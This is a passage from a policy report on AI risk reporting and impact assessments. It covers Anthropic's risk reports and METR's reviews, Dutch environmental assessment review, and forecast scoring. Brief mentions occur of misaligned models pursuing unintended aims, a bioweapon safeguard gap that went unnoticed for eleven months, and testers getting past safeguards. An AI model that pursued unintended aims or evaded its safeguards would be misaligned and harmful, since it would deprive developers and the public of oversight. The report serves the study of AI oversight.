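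Anthropic then quickly changed its public position. In a securities filing earlier that week, it had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, quoted the filing and thought the company had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's findings may have hastened the change, but the dates alone can't prove it.

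### Do the reports inform outsiders or protect the company?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found that Anthropic's August report contained a lot of new information the company did not have to disclose, "some of it rather alarming".

Considerable evidence supports this view. Anthropic revealed that one of its safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It also disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release and that was apparently more powerful than its best released one. After recent security incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". By contrast, the annual reports of British listed companies hardly ever described harm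 that AI had already caused.

The strongest objection is that Anthropic chose what to reveal. Mowshowitz's praise depends on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it", which a reader of the public version can't check. Brinsa complains that outsiders see little of the evidence and see it late. The private August report expressed less confidence than the public one, and the public learned this nearly three months later, from the evaluator. Three months is a long delay if models are improving twice as fast as before.

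The terms of outside review have sometimes favoured the company too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. When a company has a veto, readers of a favourable review can't know whether the company blocked an unfavourable one. The terms were clearly better for the November study, in which METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered.

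Both views are partly right, depending on who reads the reports. METR could use them to find mistakes, including one in a survey and a misleading sentence about acceleration. Most other readers see only the conclusions and have to decide whom to trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should demand the full version of METR's study. Under NEPA, a court could at least examine the agency's record.

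The clearest effects of risk reporting so far are on the reports themselves and on what outsiders know. It is much harder to show that the reports made any model safer. Anthropic may have kept its strongest model private for reasons unrelated to writing a report about it, and Axios noted that the company was not slowing development broadly.

Anthropic is also an unusual case. All five reviews of AI developers' risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026 were of Anthropic's reports. Critics have less to examine when a developer discloses less, so the company with the most visible mistakes may just be the one that allowed outside review. Other developers may be sending equally candid reports to regulators in the EU or California, but the public can't read most of what regulators receive.

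## Which design features would make such requirements useful for AI safety?

Outside review has the best evidence, especially when it starts early and someone has to answer the reviewers. Nobody has shown that any of these features reduces harm, so the grades below concern whether people foresee more harms and whether they change the work. A feature is "tested" if researchers measured its effect directly, "suggestive" if real cases support it but could have other explanations, and "argued only" if people have given reasons for it but have no results.

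| Feature | Problem it should fix | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Authors miss problems or play them down | Tested for finding omissions; suggestive for changing the work |
| Review while choices are open | Authors can change only the text | Suggestive |
| Screening | Reviewers waste time on harmless work | Suggestive for saving effort; argued only for catching dangerous work |
| Required alternatives | Authors list harms without considering a safer option | Suggestive |
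| A decision-maker who must respond | Nobody acts on the statement | Suggestive |
| Checks afterwards | People forget promises and never check forecasts | Suggestive |
| Disclosure of earlier ethics flags | Authors ignore a concern and try another conference | Argued only |
| AI risk sheets | Authors leave out the largest dangers | Argued only |
| Scored forecasts | Warnings are too vague to be wrong | Tested in other fields; argued only for AI research |

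### Outside review in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment has advised Dutch authorities on the quality of environmental reports since 1987. It doesn't write the reports or take part in decisions. For each review, its staff put together a group of experts who have no role in the project. The group visits the site and shows officials a draft of its advice. The officials can clarify points in the draft but can't negotiate the advice. The commission always publishes the final version, which officials can reject. Laeven (2012), in *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands*, reported that a review took six to nine weeks and that the commission's budget was about €6 million a year. A conference could fit in a review of that length, since NeurIPS took almost four months to choose its papers in 2020.

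The advice matters partly because judges read it. In one case, a province planned a road north of Heerhugowaard without studying a route to the south. The commission advised it to assess a southern route or justify leaving it out. The province assessed two southern routes and found that one didn't serve the road's purpose and the other was worse for the environment. It won in court in 2013. The road stayed in the north, but opponents now had a comparison they could challenge.

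The commission finds omissions in most of the reports it reviews. According to *Monitoring mer 2021* (Onneweer, 2022), 67% of reports lacked essential information at first review in 2018, and 91% did in 2021. The commission's latest annual report, *Jaarverslag milieueffectrapportage 2025* (Commissie mer, 2026), shows the same 91% rate in 2025, or 62 of 68 reports. Authorities revised and resubmitted 17 reports that year, and only three of those then had enough information.

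Some of these omissions are debatable. In Royal HaskoningDHV's *Onderzoek naar oorzaken van het ontbreken van essentiële informatie in milieueffectrapporten* (2024), eight of 12 officials blamed a difference of opinion with the commission. They were responsible for the reports, so they had a motive to say this, but some gaps were also easy to fill. Either way, after decades of published reviews, authors still haven't learned to satisfy the reviewers the first time. In 2012, Laeven put the share of reports with essential omissions at only 50%.

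Review has changed the documents more than the plans. Onneweer asked officials about 20 incomplete reports from 2021 that they had not sent back for another review. They said they had followed the commission's advice fully in 12 cases, partly in four and not at all in four. In 11 of the 12, they added to the report or reworded the decision without changing the plan. In the twelfth, they had to change the plan because the review had shown it would break legal limits. ICLR authors responded similarly to ethics flags, usually leaving the research unchanged.

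Dutch officials voluntarily asked for the commission's advice 101 times in 2024, according to Commissie mer (2026). By contrast, the service that advised computer security researchers on ethics closed partly because so few used it. The most likely reason for the difference is that a favourable review helps a Dutch project withstand legal challenges. More researchers would probably seek review from an AI panel voluntarily if conferences and funders gave its opinion similar weight.

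### Reviewing earlier, and reviewing less

Sadler listed early timing first among four things an assessment needs to be effective, along with clear instructions, good information and receptive decision-makers. Stanford's review before funding is the best evidence in AI research that early timing helps, and a Dutch study adds some support. In *Doorwerking m.e.r* (2012), Olde Wolbers, Oostdijk and colleagues examined a random sample of 40 assessments. When officials had asked the commission for advice before writing the report, 59% of reports passed the later review, compared with 31% of the others. These percentages imply about 16 of 27 and 4 of 13, so the gap could be due to chance. Officials who asked for early advice may also have been more careful to begin with.

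Impact statements should be required early enough to influence the research. Barnett and colleagues suggest that conferences collect ethics statements with the abstract, a week before the full paper. That might keep authors from rushing the statement on the last night, but by then they have finished the research. Nishi and colleagues propose a separate ethics submission, which authors would have to complete before submitting a full paper, at a stage when reviewers could still influence data collection and the design of experiments. That timing is right, but a conference can't easily tell whether a group wrote its plan before or after the experiments. Funders and employers can tell, because they control the money and computers.

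The main argument for screening is that early review of every project would take a lot of work. The 50 Dutch authorities that answered Onneweer's survey carried out 896 screening checks in 2021, and only 15 (under 2%) led to a full report. Developers often skip the check when a project obviously needs a full report, so the share of all projects that get one is higher. If a conference with 20,000 submissions selected the same share as the Dutch checks, it would have about 335 papers to examine in depth.

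Onneweer didn't investigate whether authorities were right about the other 881 projects, so the figures show that screening saves work but not that it catches the dangerous cases. Written decisions do allow outsiders to question the screening. When journalists in one province asked whether a data centre's water use should have required a full assessment, the municipality could point to a screening check that had found a full assessment unnecessary.

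AI conferences already screen papers through ethics flags, but reviewers raise them too inconsistently for this to work well. Factual questions would be more reliable, such as whether the paper releases a model that anyone can download, describes a new way around a safeguard, or predicts something about identifiable people. Any paper with a "yes" answer would get a full assessment. Reviewers should still be able to add papers, because no list of questions will cover every unusual danger.

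### Alternatives, and someone who must answer

If authors had to compare ways of releasing a model, as US agencies compare railway routes, they would have to explain what each option prevents and what its drawbacks are. Dutch experience suggests that such comparisons sometimes change decisions.

Olde Wolbers and colleagues could judge the assessment's influence in 29 of their 40 cases. In 17% of those, officials chose a different solution because of the assessment. This is a better result than British planning officers reported, although the researchers asked different questions. About half of the people interviewed would have acted differently without the legal requirement, mostly by studying fewer alternatives or describing the effects in less detail. But some said there had been only one real option because an earlier plan had settled the matter. Comparing release options will likewise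 offer no real choice if a company has already announced the launch.

A duty to respond to reviews evidently needs someone to enforce it. Dutch law also requires officials to explain in their decision what they did with the commission's mandatory review, but only 65% of the decisions in the sample mentioned the review. Senators in the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, later asked the government why it accepted that 39% of reports had serious shortcomings that officials might not have fixed before deciding.

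Program chairs can enforce a duty to answer reviewers by withholding acceptance, as they did at NeurIPS in 2021. For a company's model, the equivalent would be a rule that a named executive must answer the reviewers in writing before release. Nobody seems to have compared companies with and without such a rule.

### Checking after approval

Most follow-up fails because nobody collects the necessary data. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) describes an audit of 86 predictions about how the Hibernia oil platform off Newfoundland would affect jobs, housing and fishing. The auditors could check only eight, because 67 had no monitoring data and another 11 had inadequate data.

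Even a large monitoring programme can be useless. The company that ran the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan had about 7,000 samples of air, water, plants and fish. But it had changed its tests for contaminants in fish three times in the 1980s and thrown out two years of results because of quality problems. Its staff also couldn't find the plots they had marked out for monitoring vegetation. An AI company that changes its safety tests with every model will also struggle to show whether its models are becoming safer.

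Noble and Storey conclude that follow-up should check whether a project meets its objectives, and that checking the accuracy of forecasts should be left to scientists. At Hibernia, planners expected 2,265 workers in the busiest year, and 4,019 came. The extra workers could have overwhelmed the nearby villages, but the builders had planned a separate work camp that they could enlarge, so the project still met its objective of keeping disruption low.

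This argument is convincing for harms that people can correct as they go. A company that offers its model through its own service can quickly tighten a safeguard after release. But a company that lets people download its model can't recall the copies, so its forecast before release matters much more.

Independent monitors can also help. Canadian authorities approved the Ekati diamond mine in 1996 on the condition that a watchdog agency be created. The agency noticed changes in oxygen levels under winter ice, among other problems, and the mine improved its environmental management. This is a single case with no similar mine for comparison. In the Netherlands, audit committees check the monitoring of gas and salt extraction under the Wadden Sea, and both of their 2025 reviews proposed improvements or next steps. An AI watchdog would need comparable access to a company's records of misuse, which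 outsiders rarely get.

### Should an ethics flag follow a paper?

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a rejected paper confidentially disclose any earlier flag. They would give the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the issue afresh. Ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, its scores or the name of the conference.

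The secrecy is meant to prevent bias, which is a real danger. In *Prior and Prejudice*, a randomised experiment with 133 novice reviewers, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2021) told some reviewers that another conference had rejected the paper they were reviewing. Those reviewers scored it almost a point lower on a ten-point scale. Keeping the flag from ordinary reviewers should prevent most of this bias, but the ethics reviewer would still know that someone had complained. That is a particular problem when the complaint is unfounded, as it was for about a third of flagged papers at NeurIPS in 2021.

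The workload would be considerable but manageable. If three quarters of the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026 were rejected and resubmitted, ethics reviewers would have about 820 to read, which would take roughly 1,600 hours at an assumed two hours each. Conferences could reduce both the work and the unfairness by carrying over only flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

It is harder to ensure that authors are honest about earlier flags. If they hide one that a paper received at ICLR, another conference could find it in ICLR's public reviews. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so those conferences would have to share records privately. ICLR could test the idea on its own. When authors resubmit a flagged paper to ICLR a year later, the conference could pass on the old flag in a random half of cases and count how many groups change their research.

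### Risk sheets for AI research

Conference forms mostly cover familiar harms such as bias and loss of privacy. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a form about existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. Researchers who fill it in describe how their work would reduce this risk and give a scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also answer questions about weaknesses, such as whether the method depends on people being reliable.

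The most useful questions concern side effects. Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and so hasten the danger. The sheet therefore includes a question about how a project might do this. To answer it, authors have to make a case against their own project, whereas an ordinary impact statement lets them choose which harms to mention.

Few researchers seem to use the sheet apart from those who proposed it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and their co-authors attached completed sheets to some of their later papers, including *Representation Engineering* (2023). A workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS in 2022 offered prizes for good analyses of this kind. None of the main conferences requires the sheet, and nobody appears to have tested whether filling it in changes what researchers foresee or do. It was also designed for people who already want to reduce existential risk, so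 someone working on faster chips might just write "not applicable".

### Turning a warning into a forecast

To make a warning such as "could be misused" checkable, authors need to name an event, a date and a probability. For the hypothetical face generator that can show one person in many settings, they might write, "There is a 5% chance that by December 31, 2028, a police force will publicly link a romance fraud to images from our model." They should also name someone to decide whether this has happened.

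Suppose a moderator at a dating site thinks the authors are too optimistic and puts the chance at 30%. The Brier score is the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Outcome | Authors (5%) | Moderator (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Police link a fraud to the model | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
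| They don't | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |

One result proves little, because an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. Suppose the moderator and the authors each repeat their probabilities for ten similar models. If police link frauds to three, the moderator has the lower, and so better, average score, 0.21 against 0.27. If police link a fraud to only one, the authors do better, with 0.09 against 0.13.

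Forecasters get the best average score in the long run by giving the probability they believe. This encourages honest forecasts only if they care about the score. Authors who care more about getting their paper accepted will still be tempted to give a low probability of harm, such as 5%, so a conference should also ask for a forecast from someone with no stake in the paper.

There is good evidence that people can improve at this kind of forecasting. In a tournament funded by the US government, volunteers gave probabilities for world events and researchers calculated their Brier scores. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that brief training and working in teams made the forecasts more accurate. The outcomes of those events were known within months, but the harm from a research paper may take years to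 appear.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are much harder to score. If the true risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, there is a 61% chance that 50 years will pass without one. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.01% every year, which is a hundred times too low, would score better than one who correctly said 1%, and their average scores would differ by only 0.0001. We would learn who was right only after a catastrophe, when the forecast would no longer be useful.

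Forecasters can instead be scored on how well they predict warning signs. They could predict whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards against bioweapons within six months, or whether a fault in those safeguards will go unnoticed for more than 30 days. Such a fault lasted eleven months at Anthropic, so these events are common enough to produce a track record. Estimating how much each event raises the risk of a catastrophe still requires judgment.

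### What could these features cost?

Specific statements can help attackers. Fraudsters, for example, would also learn from the invented statement about the face generator which detector they can probably beat. The benefit of publishing such a statement probably outweighs the danger for fake photographs, but probably not for a method of designing toxins.

Stricter review can also make people less candid. Noble and Storey argue that environmental review discourages developers from admitting uncertainty, because developers' priority is approval. Reviewers can have this effect even without the power to refuse approval. Some of the officials Onneweer interviewed didn't send a report back to the Dutch commission because a second critical review would look bad and make the project harder to carry out.

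Authors may also go where the rules are weaker. NCEA's *Annual report 2015* records about 25% fewer advisory reports than in 2014, after the government made fewer of them compulsory and began charging for them. AI researchers can avoid requirements more easily than a Dutch province can, because they can submit to another conference, post the paper online or release a model without any paper. Common rules across the main conferences would address the first option, but only funders, employers or the law can set rules for the other two.

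Short deadlines also add pressure. Commissie mer warned in its *Position paper milieuomnibus* (2026) that the deadlines in a proposed European regulation would probably prevent it from giving some of its advice. It expected the haste to cause delays later, when courts overturned decisions based on poor reports. The commission has an interest in saying so, but AI companies racing to release models could make the same mistake.

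Confidential reporting is one answer to the first two problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from US pilots and air traffic controllers, removing their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator usually doesn't fine or suspend people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI researchers could likewise describe a serious danger to a small expert panel and publish only a short summary. An author would then have less reason to fear that being honest will get her paper rejected.

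This would work less well for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so a report without a name is fairly anonymous, but only one or two groups may be working on a particular model. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is. And the panel would face a conflict if someone reported a truly dangerous project. If it tried to stop the work, other researchers would be less willing to report, and if it did nothing, the report would have been pointless. A reasonable compromise is to promise that a report won't count against the paper's scores, but to let the panel delay publication or release when the danger is severe, and to tell authors about that exception before they report.
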